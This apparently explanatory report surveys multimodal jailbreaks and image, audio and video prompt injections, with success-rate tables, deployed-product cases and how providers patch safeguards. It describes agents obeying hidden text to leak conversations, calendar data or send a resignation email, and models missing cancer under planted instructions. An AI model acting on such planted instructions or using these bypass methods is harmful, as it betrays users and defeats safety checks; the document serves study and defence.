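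With undistorted speech, requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats succeeded 25% of the time on GPT-4o-Audio and 19% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Simple distortions of the recording raised the CBRN rate to 74% for GPT-4o-Audio and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while success rates for most general harms stayed below 10%. Requests involving child exploitation succeeded 63.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro (19 of 30 requests, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 78%) and less than 25% of the time on the other two audio models.

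The jump from 0% for text to 74% for sound is less informative than it seems because it compares two separate models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-Audio. Kumar and colleagues typed requests into the four image models but only played recordings to the three audio models. They also describe Llama 4 as robust to sound and Gemini as resistant to pictures, but their list of tested models includes Llama 4 only under images and Gemini only under audio.

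Other choices may have raised the success rates. The researchers left out of the prompts types of sample that had rarely worked on their target models. About half of Llama 4 Scout's 305 inappropriate replies were instructions with a warning. The judge assessed whether such replies were appropriate, not whether the instructions would work.

The audio results in *Beyond Text* also conflict with those of Peng and colleagues, who edited recordings in similar ways and found GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash robust. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models with 100 harmful requests. Plain speech succeeded 7.1% of the time and distorted recordings only 22.3%, even though a request counted as successful if any of its several distorted versions worked. Differences in the requests may partly explain the conflicting results, since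 *Beyond Text* had its high success rates on technical subjects and many of its prompts already used fiction or role-play.

The number of attempts also matters for audio attacks. The strongest attack that Peng and colleagues tested succeeded 96.2% of the time on average, but the attacker could revise each request up to 30 times. Some of the success also comes from methods that work on typed requests too. In tests by Feng and colleagues, putting the request in a story, which is one such method, raised the success rate from 7.1% to 37.6%.

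The clearest difference between providers in *Beyond Text* is between Llama 4 and the other two image models. Chance can't explain a gap of 60 points on 100 requests, but the gap may not be entirely due to Meta's training. As in Derner and Batistič's tests, Llama 4 ran on an outside host, while the other models ran on their developers' own services.

### Risks that a transcript leaves out

Direct encoding can also help a model respond safely, because some risks can be heard only in the speaker's voice. Wang, Liu and colleagues used a synthetic child's voice to ask questions such as how to use a power drill. GPT-4o-Audio never took the child's voice into account, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in 39.5% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 49.3%. When the researchers wrote "The speaker is a child" next to the typed question, the best text model responded appropriately 92.5% of the time.

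Sound can also carry a prompt injection, for example when a planted instruction reaches a voice agent while its user is speaking. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) reports tests of this on agents built on 11 models. On average, whispered instructions succeeded 5.8% of the time and instructions in dialect 56.2%. The rate for dialect was 53% for GPT-4o-Audio and 71.5% for two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Google's models ranged from 25% for the small Gemini 2.5 Lite to 70.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, a spread nearly as wide as that across all 11 models. Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable to whispers, at 16%. A model that understands faint or unusual speech better may also pick up more planted instructions.

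### Identical and varied video frames

Models usually process video as a series of still images, so safeguards for images might also cover video. Wang, He and colleagues tested this in *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting*, a paper for the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision. They showed each request as text in a single picture, in a video of four identical frames, and in a video of four frames that each worded it differently. Three open-weight models received 2,000 requests and two closed models received 160. Llama Guard 3 judged the replies. The table gives the success rates.

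| | One picture | Identical frames | Varied frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 35.3% | 36.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (Alibaba) | 31.8% | 34.1% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (Alibaba) | 25.7% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano (OpenAI) | 22.5% | 28.1% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 14.4% | 15.6% | 30.0% |

The researchers conclude that video is less well protected than pictures, but their evidence from videos with identical frames is weak. Across the six kinds of picture they tested, turning the picture into such a video raised the average attack success rate for three kinds and lowered it for the other three. The effect is larger with varied frames, but not all of it comes from the variation, because the researchers also chose frames that resembled harmless ones and used a typed prompt written for this attack.

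In the two Qwen models, the researchers also measured how likely a reply was to open with a refusal. Refusals were least likely with varied frames, whose internal vectors were also closest to those of harmless videos. The models tended to label varied frames "video" and identical frames "image". This fits the idea that refusal training on images applies less to input that a model processes as video, but these correlations don't establish the cause.

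In a test of defences, a system prompt designed against text in pictures reduced the attack success rate from 24.3% to 8.1% for single pictures and from 25.0% to 5.6% for videos of identical frames, but only from 38.8% to 35.6% for videos of varied frames. A system prompt written for video reduced the rate for varied frames to 26.3%. A provider that has patched the picture attack may therefore have done little against the video version.

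The size of the advantage of varied frames over a single picture depends on the judge. On Qwen2-VL, it is 12 points with Llama Guard as the judge and 6.5 with GPT-4o-mini. The gap between the two closed models is 8 points on single pictures and 4 points with varied frames, but with 160 requests each, either gap could be due to chance.

### Sound and video together

In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) presented 972 harmful requests in 24 forms, from plain text to video with speech. A model that misunderstands a recording can look safe because it gives no useful answer, so they counted only cases where the model had shown it understood the input. Five language models judged the replies by majority vote. These are the success rates for seven of the 11 models.

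| | One type of input | Text plus one other type | Text, sound and images or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9% | 25.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 20.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% |

Most models did worse as inputs were combined. The gap between the highest and lowest rates among the 11 models narrowed slightly, from 56 points for single inputs to 54 for the full combination. However, Unified-IO 2 had high rates throughout, and the gap widens from 23 points to 49 if it is excluded.

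The results also allow a rare comparison of successive releases. With all inputs combined, the attack success rate rose from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro and fell from 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash. The change in the Pro models is uncertain because Pan and colleagues report almost the same overall safety score for both, 0.76 and 0.75, although their formula gives about 0.64 for Gemini 3 Pro when applied to its listed success and refusal rates.

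All four closed models in this test are Google's, because only Gemini's programming interface accepted sound, images or video, and text together. The audio studies cover more companies but include no model from Anthropic or xAI. The OpenAI models in those studies are all versions of GPT-4o, whose audio previews date from late 2024, so differences from Gemini 3 may reflect the models' ages as much as the companies' safeguards.

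Independent replications are also scarce. Feng and colleagues note that audio studies often use different models, requests, numbers of attempts and criteria for success, so their results are hard to compare. Playing the recordings from *Beyond Text* to the models that Peng and colleagues tested, with one judge for both sets of requests, would help explain why the two studies found conflicting results on distorted speech.

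## Hidden instructions in images, shown on deployed products

In most of the attacks described so far, the user sends the harmful picture or recording. Images can also carry prompt injections, and since 2023 researchers have demonstrated these on chat services, AI browsers and coding agents.

### How a picture leads to an action

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room for under €100. One hotel has added text to a photograph on its page, instructing AI systems to book its most expensive suite. The text is too faint for the user to notice. The agent opens the page and takes a screenshot. The model reads the text together with the user's request and has no reliable way to tell that the text came from someone else. If it follows the instruction, the agent books the suite with the card saved in the user's account.

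Willison (2023), in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*, attributes the problem to the gullibility of language models. They are useful because they follow instructions, but he considered it intractable at the time to make them distinguish good instructions from bad ones.

The harm depends on what the agent can do as well as on whether the model obeys:

The probability that hidden instructions in an image cause harm is the product of three probabilities: that the agent takes in the image, that the model follows the instructions if the agent takes in the image, and that the system allows the action if the model follows the instructions.

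A company can reduce the last factor without changing the model, for example by asking the user to confirm every purchase. If the agent in the hotel example had no access to the card, it could recommend the wrong room but not pay for it. Two products built on the same model can therefore differ in safety, and a test of the model alone measures only the second factor.

Browsers give an agent unusually broad permissions. A browser's same-origin policy normally stops a script on one website from reading the user's data on another. Chaikin and Sahib point out in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that this policy doesn't stop an agent, because the agent acts through the accounts the user has logged in to. Text on one page can therefore lead to actions in the user's email or bank account.

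Even a chat service without an agent can have a harmful permission, such as contacting outside servers. In October 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed GPT-4V, the first version of GPT-4 to accept images, a cartoon with instructions in its speech bubbles. The model wrote a web address containing a summary of the earlier conversation. The chat window automatically contacted that address, which sent the summary to Rehberger's server. According to Willison, Rehberger had told OpenAI about this kind of leak in April. Blocking the chat window from contacting outside servers would have prevented the leak even if the model followed the cartoon's instructions.

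### White text and medical images

On October 14, 2023, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside posted a picture that looked like an empty white square. It contained off-white text instructing the model to say it didn't know what the text said and to mention a sale at Sephora, a cosmetics chain. When Goodside asked GPT-4V what the picture said, it followed these instructions. In the post, which DailyAI reproduces, he presented the picture as a background for web pages. The result was harmless because the model could only reply.

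In medicine, a wrong reply may be enough to do harm. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) tested whether hidden instructions could make models overlook cancer. The researchers used images from 18 patients with confirmed malignant lesions: three each of CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, skin photographs, endoscopy images and tissue samples. They asked each model to describe the image, and planted an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. The instruction was in the typed text, in the image itself or in an image shown earlier. They made 594 attacks on four models. The table gives the share of lesions that each model missed, with all three placements combined. The last column estimates how many lesions each model missed because of the attack but would otherwise have found.

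| | Missed without attack | Missed with attack | Lost because of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 17% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core (Reka) | 41% | 92% | 86% |

Clusmann and colleagues define the attack success rate as the increase in missed lesions, which is 67% for GPT-4o and 51% for Reka Core. Reka Core's rate is lower only because it already missed so many lesions without an attack. Under attack, the two models missed the same proportion of the lesions they otherwise found, while the Claude models missed about half.

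Faint text worked about as well as clearly visible text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the Claude models. Claude 3 missed 69% of lesions with visible text and 14% with faint text, while Claude 3.5 missed 58% and 33%. Claude 3 missed 35% with no attack, more than with faint text, so these small samples are noisy. The researchers also tried a system prompt that demanded ethical behaviour. It reduced the rate of successful injections from 64.8% to 27.8% for Claude 3.5 but made no significant difference for the other three models. Instructing a second copy of the model to look for malicious content did not solve the problem either.

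The researchers inserted the instructions into these images themselves, rather than having an agent fetch the images. A real attacker would have to alter a scan before it reached the model, for example at an outside imaging company or through a malicious browser extension. The attack would cause harm only if a doctor then trusted the model's answer.

An overlapping team, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), repeated the idea with video in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They put misleading text into 100 clips of operations and endoscopic examinations and asked four models questions about them. When the text was on screen for the whole clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 74% to 22% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. The gap between the best and worst models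 grew from 15 points to 34. The weakness was not specific to images, since misleading typed text lowered accuracy similarly, to 45%, 26%, 21% and 21% in the same order.

One of the planted texts, "No bleeding detected", is a false statement rather than an instruction. It made every model miss bleeding more often, and Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on those clips fell from 100% to 42%. A model trained to ignore commands in pictures might still rely on a false label, because labels in medical images are often useful. Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before answering. The false text made those assessments worse too, which suggests that it affected how the models interpreted the scene and not only their final answers.

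### Legibility and model differences

An attacker has to hide text from people while keeping it legible to the model. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026), a study from the networking company Cisco, measured how legibility affects the attack's success. The researchers drew 1,000 harmful prompts as black text on white, at 12 font sizes, and then rotated, blurred or otherwise degraded some of the pictures. They call the attack prompt injection, but by OpenAI's definition it is a jailbreak, because the user sends the harmful request. They turned off the hosting service's filters for the three commercial models. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted a reply as a success if it gave any information that could help someone with harmful intent, even with warnings.

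| | Typed text | Picture, best size | Picture, 6-pixel text | Picture, rotated 30° | Picture, heavy blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 35.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 46.6% | 21.6% | 1.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 85.0% | 75.5% | 15.0% | 37.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (Alibaba) | 48.9% | 48.2% | 23.9% | 24.9% | 25.2% |

Success rose steeply between 6 and 10 pixels and changed little at larger sizes. The rotated and blurred pictures used 20-pixel text, which succeeded 6.0%, 18.0%, 74.5% and 43.4% of the time when undistorted. Rotation therefore made no difference to GPT-4o but roughly halved the other three models' rates. Halving the contrast had little effect on any of them. But text at half contrast is still easy for a person to see, so the experiment doesn't show how well models read text as faint as Goodside's.

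The researchers also tried to predict success from the similarity between a picture and its text. They used two embedding models, which turn pictures and texts into vectors that should lie close together if the content is similar. If *v* is the picture's vector and *w* the text's vector, both scaled to length 1, the distance is

*d* = ‖*v* − *w*‖,

which is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. With one embedding model, JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 for 6-pixel text to 1.090 for 28-pixel text. Across the 12 font sizes, smaller distances went with higher success rates, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.80 for the four models. The other embedding model gave correlations between −0.81 and −0.93. The relationship mostly held for degraded pictures as well, though it was weaker for GPT-4o with the second embedding model.

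These correlations probably reflect mainly legibility. From 10 to 28 pixels, JinaCLIP's distance continued to fall, but success rates hardly changed for GPT-4o and Mistral, and Claude's fell from 21.6% to 18.0%. The distance also cannot explain why models differ, since it depends only on the picture and the text. The same 20-pixel pictures succeeded 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o and 73.8% on Mistral.

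Pictures widened the differences between models in the Cisco study. The gap between the highest and lowest success rates was 49 points for typed text and 68 points for pictures at their most effective size, and the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest rose from 2.4 to 9.8. In Derner and Batistič's tests, pictures widened the gap but reduced the ratio. Part of the change in the Cisco study comes from the choice of prompts. About half of GPT-4o's failures on typed text involved requests with optimised strings of characters, and these requests rarely worked on it as pictures.

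GPT-4o resisted harmful pictures better than Claude in the Cisco study but followed planted instructions more often than Claude in the medical study. These results fit the possibility that a provider can do well at stopping harmful users and poorly at protecting users from outsiders, but they are only suggestive because the two studies used different Claude models.

### Attacks on browsers and coding agents

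Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask its assistant about it. Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the rival browser company Brave, put instructions on a web page in text too faint for people to notice. When the user took a screenshot, Comet passed the text to the model without separating it from the user's question, and the assistant followed the instructions using its browser tools. The researchers could not tell whether the model read the text directly from the image or a separate program extracted it first. If a separate program did, a filter could check the extracted text, and the weakness would lie in how Comet handles untrusted text rather than in the model's vision.

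Chaikin and Sahib reported the problem to Perplexity on October 1, 2025, and published it on October 21, giving no date for a repair. That day they also described an attack on another AI browser, Fellou, which they had reported on August 20. Fellou resisted some hidden instructions but followed visible ones on a page that the user had only asked it to open. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that Brave is developing a similar agent for its assistant, Leo, which gives Brave a commercial interest in these findings.

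Another attack exploits the way many systems shrink large pictures before the model receives them. To shrink a picture, a program computes each new pixel from a group of old ones, and some pixels in the group count for more than others. By controlling the pixels that count most, an attacker can hide text that becomes visible only in the small version. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the security company Trail of Bits used this attack against Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. When the user uploaded an ordinary-looking picture, the agent sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

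The theft also required a permissive setting: the agent reached the calendar through an outside service, Zapier, and the default configuration for Zapier approved every action without user confirmation. A confirmation step would have let the user refuse, even after the model followed the hidden instructions. Trail of Bits got similar hidden text to work in Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant and Genspark, an agent from another company. In Google's Vertex AI Studio, the screen showed the large picture while the model received the small one, so even a careful user would have seen nothing wrong.

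Trail of Bits published the attack on August 21, 2025, but gave no date for its report to Google or for a fix. The public record on these attacks therefore does not show whether Google or Perplexity fixed its product faster.

Attackers can also hide instructions for coding agents in a project's images. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes an academic demonstration in which a project's guidance file for AI agents pointed to an image containing instructions, which a coding agent followed during a later task. A person reviewing the change that added the image might read the code without opening the image.

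DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security products, announced a related attack called InkJect on July 1, 2026. The company placed pictures containing nearly invisible or distorted text in a public code repository. In one test, a developer asked a model to add an information page to a website, and the model also added a login system with an administrator account that the attacker could use. The models could read the distorted text but software that extracts text from pictures could not, so a filter that depends on such software would have had no text to check.

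DeepKeep's announcement names four susceptible models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI. A Russian news report, *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), adds that all four followed instructions in both the nearly invisible and the distorted text. This is weak evidence about how the providers compare, because the announcement says that success rates varied between models but doesn't report them. A model that obeys once in 100 attempts would count as susceptible, as would one that always obeys.

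DeepKeep informed OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company seems to have replied publicly, and no independent team seems to have tested the claim. DeepKeep also overstates how new the attack is. Its announcement mentions little beyond one earlier academic paper, although Goodside had shown white text on a white background almost three years earlier. The more useful claim is that the models would have refused the same instructions if they were given as ordinary text. If independent tests confirmed this, it would show that protection against typed injections did not extend to images, even in models released long after GPT-4V.

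### Published injection rates

Some providers' models now have published success rates for prompt injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results that appear to come from Anthropic. The table gives the probability that an attacker who plants instructions succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2.0% |
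| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI grew from 15.3 to 18.0 percentage points, and the ratio of their rates grew from 3.8 to 10. Anthropic's rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, while OpenAI's barely changed from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. But this is a single test with one pair of releases from each company. If Anthropic ran it, it may also have trained its models against similar attacks, which would favour them over other providers' models. The rates don't separate images from text, so they don't show whether Opus 5 has become better at ignoring instructions in images.

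Rates from different tests are even harder to compare, partly because the tests may allow different numbers of attempts. Opus 5's rate was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15.

Test sets also differ in what the agent does and what counts as a failure. In the UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, a coding agent tries to fix a bug in a project that contains planted instructions. The test measures whether the agent resists the instructions, notices them and finishes the task. Task completion matters because an agent that gives up early may never reach the planted text and would then look safe. A browser agent with access to email faces different instructions and can do different harm, so its failure rate can't be fairly compared with a coding agent's. A fair comparison would give each provider's agent the same images, tasks, permissions and number of attempts, and would report separately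 how often the model followed the planted instructions and how often the product allowed the resulting action.

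## How safeguards are built and patched

A provider's safety depends on how many flaws its models have at release and how it repairs them. Companies that run their own service can change filters and account rules at any time, so two tests of the same model a month apart may give different results. Repairs could therefore widen or narrow the differences between providers even without a new model release.

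### From report to repair

Outside researchers and paid testers report some flaws, and providers find others by monitoring their own services. Willison points out that because OpenAI runs one central service, it can look for signs of new attacks across all its users and then protect everyone except the first victims.

The provider must then reproduce the flaw. A model's replies vary, so a harmful reply in a screenshot could be the usual result or one in a thousand. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that a report explain how to reproduce the flaw and how often it occurs. The provider must also decide how urgent the repair is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four criteria for judging a jailbreak: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use,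 and how easily other people could find it.

The quickest repair is usually a filter rule that blocks a pattern of text. Updating a classifier, a smaller model that separates harmful from harmless content, takes longer because the provider needs examples to train it on. Retraining the main model is slower still because the change may affect everything the model does. After a repair, the provider runs a regression test, which repeats old attacks and harmless requests to check that the attacks now fail and the harmless requests still get answers.

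| Step | What its speed depends on | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Number of repeated attempts | Anyone who can use the model |
| Filter rule | Writing a pattern and checking it on harmless requests | Whoever runs the service |
| Classifier update | Gathering examples and training a small model | Whoever runs the service |
| Retraining | Training and retesting the main model | Anyone who has the weights |
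| Regression test | Number of stored attacks and harmless requests | Anyone who can use the repaired system |

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a retrained version but can't replace the copies that people have already downloaded.

Few repair times are public. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it fixed two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day of a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body.

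Anthropic has described one classifier update in more detail. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls in response, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic trained a new classifier, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Those 18 days include the government's review, and Anthropic doesn't say when the classifier was ready, so it is unclear how long the fix took.

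Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so after a false alarm the user still gets an answer, though possibly a weaker one. The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, and it comes from the company that made the fix. Willison has written about prompt injection that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because a determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Anthropic says that in this case the answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and that weaker models could produce the same exploit code.

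### Defences for pictures, sound and video

The simplest way to check a picture is to extract its text and pass that to an existing text filter. This can fail if the extraction software misses words that the model can read, as it did with the distorted text in DeepKeep's pictures, or if the filter lets the extracted text through. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a filter that flags improbable strings of words. They set it to flag 1% of harmless texts by mistake, and their best attack on Google's Gemini 2.0 still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The injections were typed text in emails and calendar entries. Extracting them from pictures could have introduced errors, which would have made filtering harder.

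A false-alarm rate of 1% is high for a popular service. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a filter with that rate blocks about ten harmless requests for every harmful one the service receives.

A multimodal classifier examines the picture itself, ideally together with the typed text. It can catch harmful scenes that contain no words, but it may miss harm that arises only from the combination of picture and text, as models often did in Apple's VLSU benchmark. A provider can catch more of these cases by lowering the threshold for blocking, but this also causes more false refusals. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it widened this safety margin for Fable 5.

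Classifiers also differ in how much they slow a service down. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) uses classifiers that check the user's input because they add little delay and let the model's reply appear word by word. A classifier that checks the whole reply has to wait until the model has finished, but it doesn't matter whether the request came as text, a picture or a recording. In the JALMBench audio tests, such a filter stopped nearly all the spoken requests that would otherwise have succeeded. Chen and colleagues describe a version for pictures, in which a second vision-language model judges the reply and helps to improve it.

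Providers can also limit what an agent may do. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an email that OpenAI's automated attacker planted in a test inbox. The user asked the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read the planted email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before some actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. It also recommends that people use the agent while logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require a login.

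OpenAI gives no figures for how many attacks these limits stop. Keeping the agent logged out prevents it from misusing the user's accounts, but also from doing any task that needs them. Confirmations let the agent do more, but they depend on the user reading each request carefully.

Safety training on pairs of images and text aims to make the model itself resist harmful requests. The provider trains the model on harmful requests in pictures, paired with refusals. It also includes harmless pictures paired with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse pictures in general. Google's research on Gemini 2.5 shows how well a similar method can work against prompt injections in text. Shi and colleagues wrote varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email, and used automated attacks to plant instructions that fooled it. They paired each successful attack with a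 reply that carried out the user's original request, and trained the model on these pairs.

The table shows how often three automated attacks made each model send a user's passport number to the attacker. The researchers tested the smaller Flash versions of both models without the filters that Google adds in its products.

| | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
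|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Attack B | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Attack C | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

According to Shi and colleagues, the training caused no noticeable loss of ability on other tasks. But the benefit depends heavily on the attack, and a company that tested only with attack C would have concluded that it had nearly solved the problem.

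The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Attack A's success rate fell by almost half with email and hardly at all with the calendar, which suggests that the training mainly protected the tool it included. The other two attacks don't fit this explanation, because their success rates fell by more percentage points with the calendar than with email. Gemini 2.5 also differs from Gemini 2.0 in other ways, so the training may not account for the whole improvement.

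### Narrow and general repair

A narrow repair blocks only the known form of an attack, while a general repair removes the weakness that many forms of the attack exploit. For example, a rule that blocks a particular jailbreak phrase is a narrow repair, and the attacker may only need to reword the phrase. A defence can also cover too few types of input. The system prompt that Wang, He and colleagues tested against text in pictures did little against videos with varied frames.

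Peng, Michael and colleagues measured how well patches against known jailbreaks also stop variants of them. They put a classifier in front of three language models, including GPT-4o, and gave each defence one successful example of each of six kinds of text jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar examples of each kind for the defences to learn from. The strongest defence was to retrain the classifier on these examples. This reduced the success rate, as judged by a language model, by 99.6% for new attacks of the same form and by 93.6% for variants that the classifier had not seen. The share of the original success rate that remained was therefore 16 times as large for variants (6.4%) as for attacks of the known form (0.4%).

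Filter rules also worked well against the known forms, cutting the success rate more than 15-fold with a single example of each, but they lost more of their effect on variants than the retrained classifier did. Most of the classifier's advantage came from the generated examples. Without them, known attacks and variants together succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% with the full set of generated examples.

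Quick repairs may work less broadly in practice than they did in this experiment. The researchers chose the variants themselves, while real attackers can keep trying until something works. The classifier's false refusals barely rose, but the researchers acknowledge that it probably benefited from training on harmless conversations from the same collection they used to count those refusals. The experiment also covered only text.

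A regression test can mislead. Suppose Alder, the invented provider from the first section, tries two repairs and tests each on 100 old attacks and 100 new ones that testers wrote after the repair.

| | Old attacks | Fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 60% | 60% |
| After a narrow repair | 3% | 54% |
| After a general repair | 15% | 18% |

The narrow repair looks five times as good as the general one on old attacks, but it hardly helps against fresh ones. If a share *s* of real attacks are old, the average success rate is 3*s* + 54(1 − *s*) percent after the narrow repair and 15*s* + 18(1 − *s*) percent after the general one. These rates are equal at *s* = 0.75, so Alder should prefer the narrow repair only if more than three quarters of real attacks are old.

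The same problem affects comparisons between providers. If Birch makes no repair and stays at 60%, the gap between Birch and a narrowly repaired Alder is 57 points on old attacks and 6 on fresh ones. A benchmark that reuses published attacks could therefore show providers diverging when some have only patched those attacks. Old attacks can also stop working without a repair, as when further training weakened the optimised pictures of Schaeffer and colleagues. A falling success rate on old attacks is weak evidence that a model has become more robust.

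Providers both patch individual flaws and restructure safeguards more broadly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers got past early versions of its classifiers with false annotations, such as a claim that a person had already reviewed the content. Anthropic patched these flaws. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for nearly all harmful requests in a domain, and Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. The article gives no success rates for new attacks before and after the repairs, so readers can't tell how much more general the second repair was.

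### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A fixed test uses attacks developed without the defence in place. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and revises the attack to get past it. Shi and colleagues compared the two on Gemini 2.0 with eight defences, including warnings in the prompt and several kinds of classifier. They ran three automated attacks against each defence, and the adaptive version did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 comparisons.

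In the other eight, adapting the attack made it less effective. The researchers suspect that some defences give the attacking program a confusing signal to learn from without making the model safer. A careful test should therefore use both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate. Even that rate may understate what a better attacker could achieve. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

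Some providers now run adaptive tests continuously. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent in Atlas and gave this attacker access to the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. When the attacker found a new class of prompt injection, OpenAI retrained the agent on such attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI also uses the results to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. Google runs automated attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

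Such tests are good for finding flaws but hard to use for comparing companies. OpenAI can't examine the hidden reasoning of a competitor's agent, so its attacks on its own products may be stronger than any it could make on others. A fair comparison would need an outside tester with the same access to each provider's system and the same amount of time or computing power to adapt its attacks.

### How outsiders report flaws

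Software companies have long invited outsiders to report security flaws, through unpaid disclosure programmes or through bug bounties, which pay a reward. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. It found no reporting channel at 36% of them, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among developers of foundation models, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws or included AI products in the scope of their programmes.

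A company that accepts reports of ordinary security flaws may still not accept reports of jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found that 71% of disclosure policies covered prompt injections, but only 27% covered jailbreaks. Prompt injections resemble ordinary security flaws, while many companies treat jailbreaks as a content issue. Disclosure programmes may therefore do more to protect users from outsiders than to stop users from getting harmful help.

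In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a formal route for reporting jailbreaks. Both offer bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in Anthropic's programme covers even flaws that the company has already fixed. As a result, the public can't see how many serious jailbreaks people find or how quickly companies repair them. After the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic opened a separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement and may also report it to other affected companies.

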